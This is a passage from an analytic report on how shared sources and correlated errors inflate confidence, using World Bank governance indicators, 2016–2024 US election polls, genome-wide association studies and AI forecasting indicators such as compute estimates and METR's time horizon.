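Transparency International's *The Methodology of the TI Corruption Perceptions Index 2006* (2006) gives some support to the idea that experts influence one another. It says a small number of country experts produce each of these assessments and check their conclusions in discussions with peers. This is ordinary quality control when the peers work for the same organisation, but if they work for a competitor, two sources could end up with the same mistake.

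### When agreement earns a higher weight

The World Bank can't observe a source's error variance, so it estimates the variance from how closely the source agrees with the others. This works if the errors are independent, because the sources that agree most must then be the most accurate. But if experts copy one another, they will also agree, and the model will count their agreement as precision.

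In Knack's example from the 2002 and 2004 indicators, Nations in Transit, a set of expert ratings, had 24 times the weight of BEEPS, a survey that asked firms in mostly the same countries about bribes and other obstacles. An independent survey could get a low weight just because it doesn't share the experts' errors.

To see how this could happen, suppose that three experts and one survey are all equally accurate, with an error variance of 0.5. The survey's errors are independent, but the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.6. The experts' ratings will then have a correlation of (1 + 0.3)/1.5, or 0.87, with one another, and of 1/1.5, or 0.67, with the survey. A model that assumes independence can explain this pattern only by deciding that the experts are very accurate and the survey is not:

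| | Each expert | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| True error variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error variance the model estimates | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Weight the model gives | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Best weight | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The survey should have about twice the weight of each expert, but gets only a sixth of it. The model would give a margin of ±0.35, but the correct margin for its estimate is ±0.83. Adding a fourth expert who read the same reports would reduce the survey's weight even further.

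Knack suggested giving equal weight to each type of source: surveys of firms, surveys of households, ratings by experts in each country, and ratings set by a central team. This assumes that the types are largely independent, which is more plausible than assuming that every source is. Knack also thought that one firm survey, one household survey and one expert rating might be more informative than nine expert ratings. The formula for the effective number of sources supports this if the experts' errors have a correlation above 0.25, because nine expert ratings then count as fewer than three independent sources of the same quality.

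### How much wider the margins could be

Knack considered it impossible to measure how dependent the sources were, so didn't calculate corrected margins. Kaufmann and colleagues had acknowledged the problem when they launched the indicators in 1999, and run simulations showing that correlated errors would increase the standard errors.

The size of the increase is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose nine sources rate a country, each with a known error variance of 0.5, and every pair of errors has the same correlation. The World Bank's rule of thumb is that two countries differ significantly if their 90% intervals don't overlap, so the last column gives the smallest gap that would count:

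| Correlation between errors | Effective number of sources | Margin of error | Gap needed between two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | ±0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | ±0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | ±0.58 | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | ±0.71 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | ±0.81 | 1.62 |

A correlation of only 0.2 widens the margin by 55%, and one of 0.6 more than doubles it. Comparisons between very corrupt and very clean countries would still hold, since their scores can differ by three or four points, but many comparisons between neighbours in the ranking would no longer be reliable.

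The overlap rule provides some protection because it is stricter than a standard test. Two equally uncertain scores can differ significantly at the 10% level even when their intervals overlap somewhat. In this example, the extra strictness makes up for a correlation of up to about 0.14.

### The reply and its test

In *The worldwide governance indicators project*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007) answered eleven criticisms from four papers, including Knack's. Two concerned the independence of the sources. According to a summary by the research service GSDRC, they argued that sources using similar reports may agree simply because they are accurate.

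This is a fair point, so a high correlation between experts can't prove that they share errors. But the point doesn't show that their errors are independent, and the published margins depend on their independence.

The same three economists had proposed a test for copying in 2006. Commercial raters could easily see each other's scores, but surveys of firms collect their answers separately. If the raters copy one another, their ratings should correlate more strongly with each other than with the surveys. If they also adjust their ratings every year to remove disagreements, the correlations between them should rise over time.

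Kaufmann and Kraay repeated the test in 2024 with data from 2005 onwards. They compared four commercial raters, including the EIU and the publisher of the International Country Risk Guide, with the executive surveys by the World Economic Forum and IMD. For five of the six indicators, the raters agreed no more with each other than with the surveys. Correlations between the raters also stayed flat or declined slightly. Kaufmann and Kraay called this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive" and concluded that correlated errors may not matter much for the indicators.

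The results are good evidence against the simplest version of Knack's argument, in which commercial raters copy only from one another and grow more alike every year. They are weaker evidence against copying that had reached a steady level by 2005, because that would also produce a flat line. They also don't contradict the increase Knack found, which covered earlier years, one region and a different set of raters.

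### What the comparison can miss

Equal correlations show that the raters' errors are independent only if the raters and the surveys are about equally accurate. Suppose the raters have an error variance of 0.6 and the surveys, which average many answers, have one of 0.2. With independent errors, the correlation would be 0.63 between two raters and 0.72 between a rater and a survey. If both correlations are actually 0.72, the test shows no gap, but the raters' errors must have a correlation of about 0.26, so four raters provide only as much information as 2.3 independent ones.

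Comparing expert ratings with surveys can also overstate copying. Kaufmann and Kraay point out that experts might agree more with each other than with surveys because the experts are more accurate. Experts might also agree because they measure the same kind of corruption. In Knack's data, the broad expert ratings mostly tracked bribes for things such as licences and taxes. They were almost unrelated to what firms reported about corruption in government contracts, where the highest of 12 correlations was 0.27. A low correlation between expert ratings and a survey question about contracts would therefore be poor evidence of copying.

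The choice of survey also matters a lot. In a separate reply to other critics, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi reported that the World Economic Forum's survey had a correlation of 0.74 with IMD's survey on government effectiveness in 2005, but only 0.43 with BEEPS, the lowest of all the sources they listed. BEEPS covers a single region, which tends to lower correlations, but it also asks firms more about their own experience. Using BEEPS in the test might have given a very different result.

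The two surveys that Kaufmann and Kraay used are the ones Knack trusted least. The World Economic Forum asks executives to compare their country with a world standard, and Knack suspected that some executives look up international rankings before answering. If the EIU also takes the survey into account, as Knack believed, copying would raise the correlation between raters' scores and survey results and hide the gap the test is meant to detect.

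Reputation could have the same effect without any copying. If a country is widely believed to be corrupt, analysts and executives may both rate it poorly, even those who have never seen a bribe there. When the country improves, they may all be slow to notice. Comparing expert ratings with surveys of executives can detect an error that only the experts share, but not one that both groups picked up from the same news coverage.

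### What the World Bank has changed

The World Bank has removed some of the most obvious overlaps. It doesn't use the Corruption Perceptions Index, which compiles other ratings. It has also dropped parts of the Heritage Foundation's Index of Economic Freedom and a set of ratings by a European development bank, because they had come to rely explicitly on other sources. When one source answers several questions on the same topic, the World Bank averages the answers, so an analyst who answers five questions doesn't count as five sources.

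Knack had complained that outsiders couldn't get the data behind the scores. The World Bank now publishes the data it uses from each source, although it gives only averages for a few commercial products. Outside reviewers asked for tests of how much the scores depended on each source and on the weights. The World Bank's *External Review of the Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024) then listed several new resources, including a spreadsheet for repeating the calculation and a dataset of the weights.

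Kaufmann and Kraay also found that giving every source equal weight produced very similar scores. That is reassuring about the scores, but it doesn't address the margins of error. Equal weighting also differs from Knack's proposal, because a country with nine expert ratings and one survey would still get 90% of its score from the experts.

A new team revised the method in December 2025. Their model, described in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), allows the world average to change over time and keeps each source's error variance the same in every year. They also put the scores on a 0–100 scale and added three household surveys. The 35 sources now consist of 14 surveys and 21 sets of expert ratings. More surveys should help if their errors differ from the experts', though a survey that rarely agrees with the experts may still get little weight.

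Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that experts' judgements may overlap, and they exclude ratings that explicitly draw on existing sources. This rule can't exclude ratings by an analyst who privately checks a competitor's score. They also require sources to be independent, by which they mean that a national government must not be the sole producer. The formula for the standard error is otherwise unchanged and still treats the sources' errors as independent. Under that assumption, more than 60% of country pairs had significantly different scores in 2024.

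## Polls and forecasts in the 2016 US election

Unlike the World Bank, election forecasters can check their margins of error against the vote count. In the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters used largely the same state polls but reached very different levels of confidence, mainly because they made different assumptions about how wrong the polls could all be at once.

*Statistical Models and Uncertainty*, a university course page, reproduces the chances of a Hillary Clinton win that the New York Times listed the day before the vote:

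| Forecaster | Chance of a Clinton win |
|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | Over 99% |
| Huffington Post | 98% |
| Daily Kos | 92% |
| PredictWise | 89% |
| New York Times | 85% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% |

Donald Trump won the election, although Hillary Clinton finished 2.1 points ahead in the national vote. The presidency depends on electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins there. Trump carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where the polls had shown Clinton ahead. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned a review of what went wrong. That review, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017), put Trump's combined margin in those states at 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

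### Three states and one error

On the morning of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*. If the results were independent, his chance of winning all three would be 0.8%, the product of these numbers. If they were as closely linked as possible, it would be 16.5%, the lowest of the three.

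Suppose a candidate leads by two points in each of three states, and the polling error on each lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points. The candidate loses a state if the polls there overstate the lead by more than two points, which has a probability of 25.2%. If the errors are independent, the probability of losing all three states is 0.252³, or 1.6%.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Each can be split into a shared error c, with a standard deviation of 3√0.8 = 2.68 points, and the state's own error, with one of 3√0.2 = 1.34. Once c is fixed, only the independent errors remain, so the chance of losing all three is

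Φ((−2 − c)/1.34)³

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a negative c means that the polls were too favourable. If c is −2, each state is a coin flip and the chance is 12.5%. If c is −4, it is 81%. Averaging over all values of c gives 13.7%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Loses all three states | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Splits them | 56.6% | 24.4% |
| Wins all three states | 41.8% | 61.9% |

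The correlation makes winning every state more likely, and losing every state more than eight times as likely. The chance of losing any particular state is 25% in both columns, so a forecaster could get every state's probability right and still be badly wrong about the election.

### How the forecasters treated shared error

The Princeton forecast allowed for shared error but assumed that it would be very small. Sam Wang explained his method two days before the vote in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016). He first calculated a probability for each of 56 contests from the state polls, then combined them as if they were independent. He also worked out how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. This distance, the "Meta-Margin", was 2.6 points in Clinton's favour.

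The last step allowed for an error common to all the polls. Wang used a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does. The chance of a win is then

P = F₃(M/σ)

where M is the Meta-Margin, σ is the assumed size of the shared error and F₃ is the cumulative t-distribution. With M fixed at 2.6, the forecast depends entirely on σ:

| Assumed shared error (points) | Chance of a Clinton win |
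|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 72% |

Wang had assumed an uncertainty of less than one point. In a December post, the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) estimated that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points. With these two values, the same lead and formula nearly reproduce both forecasts.

Wang chose the low figure because the Meta-Margin had typically missed by only 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections. But six elections are a small sample, and Wang had set the value months earlier, when it seemed a minor parameter. By 6 November, Wang accepted that 1.1 points was more reasonable, but thought it wrong to change the calculation so late. On election night, Wang admitted in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Looking ahead* to having underestimated the shared error by a factor of five.

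In a later email to a New York Times reporter, published by the Princeton Election Consortium, Wang wrote that a shared error of two points would have given Clinton a 68% chance. That figure seems to assume a lead of 1.1 points. With the 2.6-point lead Wang had reported two days before the vote, her chance would have been 86%. A better value for σ would therefore have removed much of the overconfidence, but not all.

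FiveThirtyEight had not published its code, so outsiders had to infer how its model worked. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) concluded that the model appeared to include a bias affecting every state, with a standard error of about 2%. This may be consistent with Wang's four points, since a two-point error in one candidate's share of the two-party vote changes the lead by four. FiveThirtyEight also modelled relationships between states, which Wang thought helped with individual states but added little to the national probability.

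Drew Linzer, who made the Daily Kos forecast, wrote on Votamatic that FiveThirtyEight had trusted the polls less, not read them as more favourable to Trump. In his account, this widened the range of possible results in both directions and pulled Clinton's chance towards 50%.

According to Kennedy and colleagues, the Huffington Post estimated Clinton's national lead at 4.9 points, while FiveThirtyEight estimated it at 3.6. Some of the Huffington Post's greater confidence in a Clinton win therefore probably came from this larger lead rather than from different assumptions about shared error.

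A single election also can't show which probability was right. Trump's win was 29 times as likely under a forecast of 71% for Clinton as under one of 99%, which is strong evidence against the most confident forecasts. But it was only about twice as likely under 71% as under the New York Times's 85%, so the result is only weak evidence that the 71% forecast was the better of those two.

### Why the state polls missed together

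Kennedy and colleagues found that state polls in the last two weeks of the campaign missed the final margin between Clinton and Trump by 5.1 points on average. The polls overstated Clinton's margin by an average of 3.0 points, whereas unrelated errors would mostly have cancelled out. The overstatement was largest in the Upper Midwest, while polls in Colorado and Nevada tended to overstate Trump's support.

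The review found good evidence for two main causes. Many voters decided in the last week, and those in the closest states favoured Trump. College graduates are also more likely to answer polls, and many state pollsters didn't weight their samples to correct for this.

| State | Polls' average overstatement of Clinton's lead | Estimated Trump gain from late deciders | Final polls weighted by education |
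|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 6.5 points | 4.3 points | 27% |
| Pennsylvania | 4 to 5 points | 2.3 points | 33% |
| Michigan | 3.5 points | 1.4 points | 18% |

Late decisions were a shared cause of error in the forecasts, because some voters made up their minds after pollsters had called them. A poll could therefore be accurate when it was taken and still lead to a bad forecast. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) also attributes a sizeable part of the increase in bias in 2016 to the large number of undecided voters.

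The surplus of graduates in the samples was an error the polls shared, because better weighting would have changed their results even if every vote had stayed the same. The University of New Hampshire's last poll had Clinton 11 points ahead in a state she won by 0.4 points, and weighting by education would have produced a tie. In a Michigan State University poll, the same correction would have cut Clinton's lead from 17 points to 10.

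Failing to adjust for education had done little harm to polls in earlier elections. In 2012, the most and least educated voters both favoured Barack Obama, so a sample with too many highly educated voters and too few of the least educated could still be about right. In 2016, support for Clinton rose steadily with education, so this common practice pushed many pollsters' results towards her, even those of pollsters with good records in past elections.

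Education can't fully explain the polling errors, though. Among five online pollsters that covered the same seven contests, those that weighted by education were no more accurate than the others. Kennedy and colleagues also found little support for the theory that Trump's supporters hid their views from interviewers.

### How much of a poll's error is shared

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues measured shared error across many elections in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018). They compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state contests for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014.

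Their model splits the error in the same way as the c and eᵢ at the start of this report. Each contest has a bias common to all its polls, which can change steadily as election day approaches. The remaining variance of poll i is

σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τ²

Here nᵢ is the number of respondents and pᵢ is the Republican share that the poll would show on average, including the bias. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second, τ², covers everything else that makes polls of the same contest differ, such as each firm's methods. *Survey Statistics* (2026), which restates the model, uses the example of a 2012 Tennessee poll with 609 respondents. Sampling error alone would give that poll a standard error of about two points.

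The results below are in points of the two-party vote share, so the corresponding errors in a candidate's lead are twice as large:

| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical total error (root mean square) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from simple random sampling | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of real to expected error | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| Stated 95% intervals that contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |
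| Average size of the shared error | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Each poll's own error (approximate) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Across all the contests, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins of error implied. The last row is a rough calculation that assumes shared errors are normally distributed and subtracts their variance from the total.

Under the same assumption, shared error makes up about half the error variance in Senate and governor polls, and about 36% in presidential polls. Ten Senate polls then provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and ten presidential polls about as much as 2.4.

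Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people, use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote and correct for missing respondents in similar ways. Biases were also correlated across races for different offices in the same state, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. Voters changing their minds during the campaign probably wasn't the main cause of the errors, because polls taken a week before an election were about as inaccurate as those taken a month before.

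### Fixing one cause did not fix the error

By 2020, most pollsters had corrected the weighting problem. Of the 317 late state presidential polls that disclosed their adjustments, 92% allowed for education. Late deciders split evenly that year. Yet the national polls had their largest error in 40 years, and state polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by 4.3 points, according to AAPOR's next review, by Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*. (The lead author is Josh Clinton, a political scientist.)

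Every method of interviewing and sampling produced an error in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that people who answered polls differed politically from those who didn't, even within the same party. The reviewers couldn't confirm this, because nobody knows how the people who refused to answer voted. *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, noted that some of the errors were in the same places as in 2016.

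Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, found that 2024 polls across all offices were off by 3.3 points on average, regardless of direction, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. But the polls overstated Democrats' leads by 2.7 points on average, the third presidential election in a row in which they erred in that direction. The two averages would be equal if every poll had erred in the same direction. The second was 60% of the first in 2016 and 82% in 2024, so errors became smaller, but averaging polls could remove a smaller share of them.

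The 2024 polls were also unusually close to one another, and some observers suspected pollsters of adjusting their results to match their competitors'. Pasek and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it. They thought the polls were probably closer because more firms were weighting by party or past vote. Similar methods can therefore bring polls closer together even when pollsters don't look at each other's results.

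### Measuring shared error from past misses

Because elections repeat, a forecaster can estimate σ from the record instead of guessing it. The AAPOR reviews give the average error in the Democratic lead for each presidential election since 2000. A plus sign means that the polls were too favourable to the Democrat:

| Election | Average error in state presidential polls (points) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | −1.9 |
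| 2004 | +0.8 |
| 2008 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | −2.3 |
| 2016 | +3.0 |
| 2020 | +4.3 |
| 2024 | +2.7 (polls for all offices) |

The first four errors, which were available before the 2016 election, have a root mean square of 1.5 points, between the values of σ that Princeton and FiveThirtyEight assumed. In Wang's formula, that gives Clinton a 90% chance. But with only four elections, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.9 to 4.4 points, which includes FiveThirtyEight's value and almost includes Princeton's.

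Using all seven elections raises the estimate to 2.5 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.1, so Princeton's assumption looks clearly too low. These intervals treat each election's error as independent of the last, which is questionable after three misses in the same direction. If each miss were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would match a quarter of the time, so this could still be chance. A forecaster who subtracted three points from the Democrat's lead in 2024 would have done well, but correcting the 2016 forecast for the 2012 error would have made it worse.

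Pollsters face nearly the same question every four years, yet 24 years of presidential elections have narrowed the size of the shared error only to within a factor of three. AGI timelines have no comparable record, and AI will reach each milestone only once.

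## Tests that trace where the numbers come from

Before AGI arrives, forecasters can trace where two indicators' numbers came from to find out whether the indicators share a source. This finds only sources that somebody recorded or that left a mark in the data.

### Drawing a source graph

A source graph is a diagram with arrows running from raw sources, through datasets and calculations, to published indicators. To draw one, an analyst starts with an indicator, lists the numbers that go into it, and traces each one back to something a person measured or disclosed.

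The table shows where the numbers come from for Epoch AI's training compute estimates, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and the AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder. Epoch's overview of the ECI described 41 benchmarks, and its more recent *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with scores for 264 models.

| Raw source | Training compute | ECI | Time horizon | Automated coder forecast |
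|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on their own models | Yes | 14 benchmarks | No | Through the ECI |
| Benchmark runs by Epoch and other outsiders | For some closed models | 44 benchmarks | No | Through the ECI |
| METR's task results and human times | No | 1 benchmark | Yes | Directly and through the ECI |
| Chip specifications | Yes | No | No | No |

Five of the six pairs of indicators share at least one raw source. Training compute and the time horizon share none, so agreement between those two should be stronger evidence than agreement between any other pair.

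The result depends on how far back the analyst traces the numbers. One step back, training compute comes from Epoch's model database and the ECI comes from its benchmarking hub, which look like separate datasets. Their overlap appears only at the next step back, where benchmark scores feed into both. A graph would also count one source as two if it treated Our World in Data's compute series as separate from Epoch's because the names differ.

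Counting arrows is a poor way to judge how much each one matters. METR supplies only one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks but the entire time horizon. Some arrows are also easy to miss. For example, Epoch AI fits the ECI to all the data at once, so a new result for one model can slightly change other models' scores even when their own data stayed the same.

The analyst needs a record for each number, not just for each dataset, to draw a good graph. Even a complete graph shows only where an error could spread, not whether there is one. It also leaves out unrecorded influences, such as a forecaster reading a colleague's draft.

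### Costa's audit of the public record

The next step is to measure how heavily the evidence relies on each source, as Costa (2026) did in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* for public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa had set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the records couldn't support the analysis and audited them instead.

The sample covers 62 AI systems and 71 quantitative results. Of those results, 62 come from benchmarks, and the other nine include four field experiments. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 results (73%), and 15 other sources supplied the remaining 19.

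Costa summarised this with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … 

Here s is each source's share of the results, and H is the sum of the squared shares. METR supplied 52 of the 71 results, so its share contributes (52/71)², or 0.536. The other fifteen sources together add less than 0.01. H is therefore 0.542 and 1/H is 1.85, which means the record is as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had supplied equal numbers of results.

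This is the effective number of sources under one extreme assumption, that all results from the same source have the same error and different sources have independent ones. If the errors of two results from one source have a correlation of ρ, the effective number for an average of n results is

n_eff = 1/(ρH + (1 − ρ)/n)

With Costa's figures, this gives 1.85 when ρ is 1, 3.6 when ρ is 0.5 and 8.4 when ρ is 0.2. These 71 results measure different things, so nobody would average them in practice. The 1.85 is therefore best taken as a description of the record, not a correction to apply to a forecast.

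Costa also counted how many systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon:

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight (anyone can download them) | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, and none of them was open-weight. This is a serious problem because compute and the time horizon are the only pair in the source graph with no shared source, and we can hardly use one to check the other when so few systems have both. None of the closed systems released in 2026 had a compute estimate, so the gap is worst for the newest models. Estimating the missing compute values from benchmark scores would bring back the circularity described earlier.

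New versions of a benchmark cause another break in the record. For seven systems METR measured on both versions of its time horizon, Costa found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A similar comparison of six systems on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro gave slopes from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on how Costa transformed the scores. Comparisons this small can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

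### How far to trust the figure of 1.85

The concentration depends largely on which systems are in the sample, and one author, Costa, selected them. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the original forecast, which relied on compute and capability data, so METR's results were likely to feature heavily. Costa acknowledges that the sample is not a census, lists four systems known to be missing, and says the percentages describe only this audit.

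The 52 METR results Costa counted appear to be two figures for each of 26 systems, the task lengths at which the system succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45 results and raise the effective number from 1.85 to about 2.9.

Which results the audit includes could matter even more. Each of the ECI's 264 models has at least four scores, for a total of at least 1,056, about 15 times the audit's 71 results. If Costa had added them all and treated Epoch's hub as a single source, the effective number of sources would have fallen to about 1.1. Treating each leaderboard as a separate source would probably have raised it above 1.85.

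Costa's broader point is more robust than the number. METR's 52 results came from one set of tasks and one procedure, so they are not 52 replications. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and says the real problem is the lack of other long-running programmes that would reveal any bias in METR's. A concentration index can't detect such a bias, because it would have the same value even if METR's measurements were perfect.

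### The correlation that overlap creates

When two indicators are averages, their overlap gives the correlation between their errors. Suppose one averages n₁ observations, the other averages n₂, and m observations are in both. If all the observations are independent and have error variance σ², the covariance of the two averages is mσ²/(n₁n₂), and their variances are σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

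ρ = m/√(n₁n₂)

The earlier estimate for temperature reconstructions used this formula, which can also show how much it matters that the ECI includes METR's benchmark. If the ECI were a simple average of 59 equally noisy benchmarks, including METR's, its error would have a correlation of 1/√59, or 0.13, with the error in the time horizon. The two measures would then be equivalent to 1.77 independent ones, only slightly fewer than two.

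But few models have scores on all 59 benchmarks, and the overlap matters more for models with fewer scores. The correlation would be 0.32 for a model with ten scores, including METR's, and 0.5 for one with the minimum of four. At a correlation of 0.5, the two measures are worth only 1.33 independent ones.

The formula needs an exact count of the shared observations and assumes that the rest have nothing in common. If developers had trained a model for many of the benchmarks at once, the true correlation would be higher than the formula gives.

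### Finding overlap that nobody recorded

Geneticists have a similar problem on a much larger scale, because many genome-wide association studies include the same people. In these studies, researchers test a very large number of DNA variants for links to a trait such as height or a disease. They usually publish summary results, from which the duplicates can't be removed. *Meta-Analysis of Genome-wide Association Studies with Overlapping Subjects* (Lin and Sullivan, 2009) describes a way to combine such studies.

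*A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies* (LeBlanc, Zuber and colleagues, 2018) extended this work to studies of different traits. For measured traits, it multiplies the formula above by the correlation between the traits. Two studies of the same trait with 12,500 people each, 5,000 of them in both, would have a correlation of 0.4. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 100,000 variants with no real effects and used one study's results to help pick out variants in another. Overlap between the studies produced an average of 245 false discoveries, and correcting for the calculated correlation removed them all.

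Often nobody knows how large the overlap is. Nguyen, Büyükgöl and colleagues (2026), in *A resource of “bottom-line” variant associations for 1,281 complex traits*, tried to exclude overlapping studies by hand, but couldn't always tell from the publications whether a small study was part of a larger one. To see how much this mattered, they set aside the largest study of each trait and pooled the others as if they were independent. Only 27% of the resulting associations also appeared in the study they had set aside. When they used only the largest remaining study instead of pooling, 84% did.

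Cross-trait LD score regression can detect overlap from the summary results alone. A variant's LD score measures how strongly it is correlated with other variants, mostly its neighbours on the chromosome. According to Bulik-Sullivan, Finucane and colleagues (2015), in *An Atlas of Genetic Correlations across Human Diseases and Traits*, the expected product of a variant's test statistics in two studies is

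E(z₁z₂) = (g√(N₁N₂)/M) × L + rNₛ/√(N₁N₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the variant's test statistics, L is its LD score, M is the number of variants and g is the genetic covariance of the two traits. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people in the two studies, Nₛ is the number in both, and r is the correlation between the traits among those people.

The two terms separate a common cause from a shared error. If the same genes affect both traits, a variant with a high LD score reflects more of those effects from neighbouring variants, so the product of the test statistics rises with L. Chance errors from reusing the same people raise the product by the same amount whatever the variant's LD score. On a graph of the product against L, shared genetic effects therefore change the slope, while overlap in participants changes the intercept, the height of the line where L is zero.

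Suppose two studies have 50,000 people each, the traits have a correlation of 0.5, and the intercept is 0.1. Then Nₛ, the number of people in both studies, is about 0.1 × 50,000/0.5 = 10,000. In simulations by Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues where everyone was in both studies, the estimated genetic correlation averaged 0.49, and the true value was 0.50.

The intercept is imperfect evidence of overlap because it also changes if both studies fail to adjust for the same differences in ancestry. *Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices* adds that the threshold for detecting overlap depends on the studies' sizes and how heritable the trait is.

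AI forecasters can't directly apply this method. It needs a very large number of data points and a known quantity, like the LD score, that changes the real relationship but not the shared error. Only a few hundred AI models have enough scores to compare, and the LD score has no obvious equivalent for them. Release date, for example, would not work because training aimed at benchmarks may also have increased over time.

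### Copied mistakes

Another approach is to look for identical errors. Two sources that make the same unusual mistake probably have a common origin, whereas sources that agree on a true value may have each got it right independently. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) turned this idea into a formula in *Integrating Conflicting Data*.

Let q be the chance that an independent entry is wrong, and suppose there are k equally likely wrong values. Two independent sources both give the true value with probability (1 − q)² and the same false value with probability q²/k. If one source copies a share c of its entries from the other, these probabilities become (1 − q)c + (1 − q)²(1 − c) and qc + (q²/k)(1 − c). The table uses q = 0.2, k = 100 and c = 0.8, the values that Dong and colleagues used for their real data:

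| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 64% | 76.8% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.04% | 16% | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different values | 36% | 7.2% | Divided by 5 |

If the initial probability of copying is 20%, ten shared true values raise it to 61%, but a single shared false value raises it to 99%.

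The analyst needs to know which values are false, but copying makes this harder because copied errors can win a majority vote. To address this, Dong and colleagues repeatedly estimated which values were true and which sources were copying. In one small example, the first round gave an 87% chance that two sources that agreed on three facts were dependent. The next round treated those facts as true, and the probability fell to 18%. For three other sources that shared errors, the probability stayed at 97% or more.

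They also tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. Of the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, 508 were probably dependent. They checked 100 books against the covers, and the most common author list was right for 71 of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also allowing for differences in accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89. The stores that others copied most weren't especially reliable, since a vote among the ten most copied was right only 58% of the time.

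In AI data, an exact match between two estimates can be as strong a sign of a shared source as a shared mistake. Epoch put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If another list gave exactly that figure without citing Epoch, it would likely have been copied, even if it were correct, because an independent estimate could easily have been 2 or 6 × 10²⁵. But two lists could also match because both used a number from the same developer. Dong and colleagues count this as dependence too, as does *Data Fusion* (2015), a later account of the method.

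*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copying from an accurate source is much harder to detect because it leaves few shared mistakes. Partial copying is also a problem. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, overturning one true value took about 500 dishonest sources when they copied 80% of their entries from one another, but only six when they copied half.

### Following a correction

Corrections can reveal copying, as mistakes can. If a source fixes an error and another publication makes the same change soon after, the second probably relies on the first. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* describes methods that use the timing of updates to detect copying between sources whose data change.

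A correction to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, could provide a test. The first version had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3, the easier part. Epoch AI now rescales those scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. A model that got 40% therefore counts as having scored 70% (0.40/0.57), unless it also has a score on the corrected version, which Epoch AI uses instead. An analyst could recalculate the ECI with and without this change and see which forecasts move. The AI Futures Project's forecast might move a little, but METR's time horizon should not.

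Checking which indicators move when a source is corrected applies the earlier test for telling a shared error from a common cause. Any indicator that moves must depend on that source, and dividing the change in the indicator by the change in the source shows roughly how strong the dependence is.

This test requires dated versions of both the source and the indicator. Epoch AI's changelog for its model database shows, for example, that Epoch changed its power formula in May 2025 to account for models trained before modern data centres. If someone else's power figures for old models changed in the same way a few months later, they would probably have come from Epoch. However, the changelog omits some changes, such as when Epoch raised the citation threshold for notable models.

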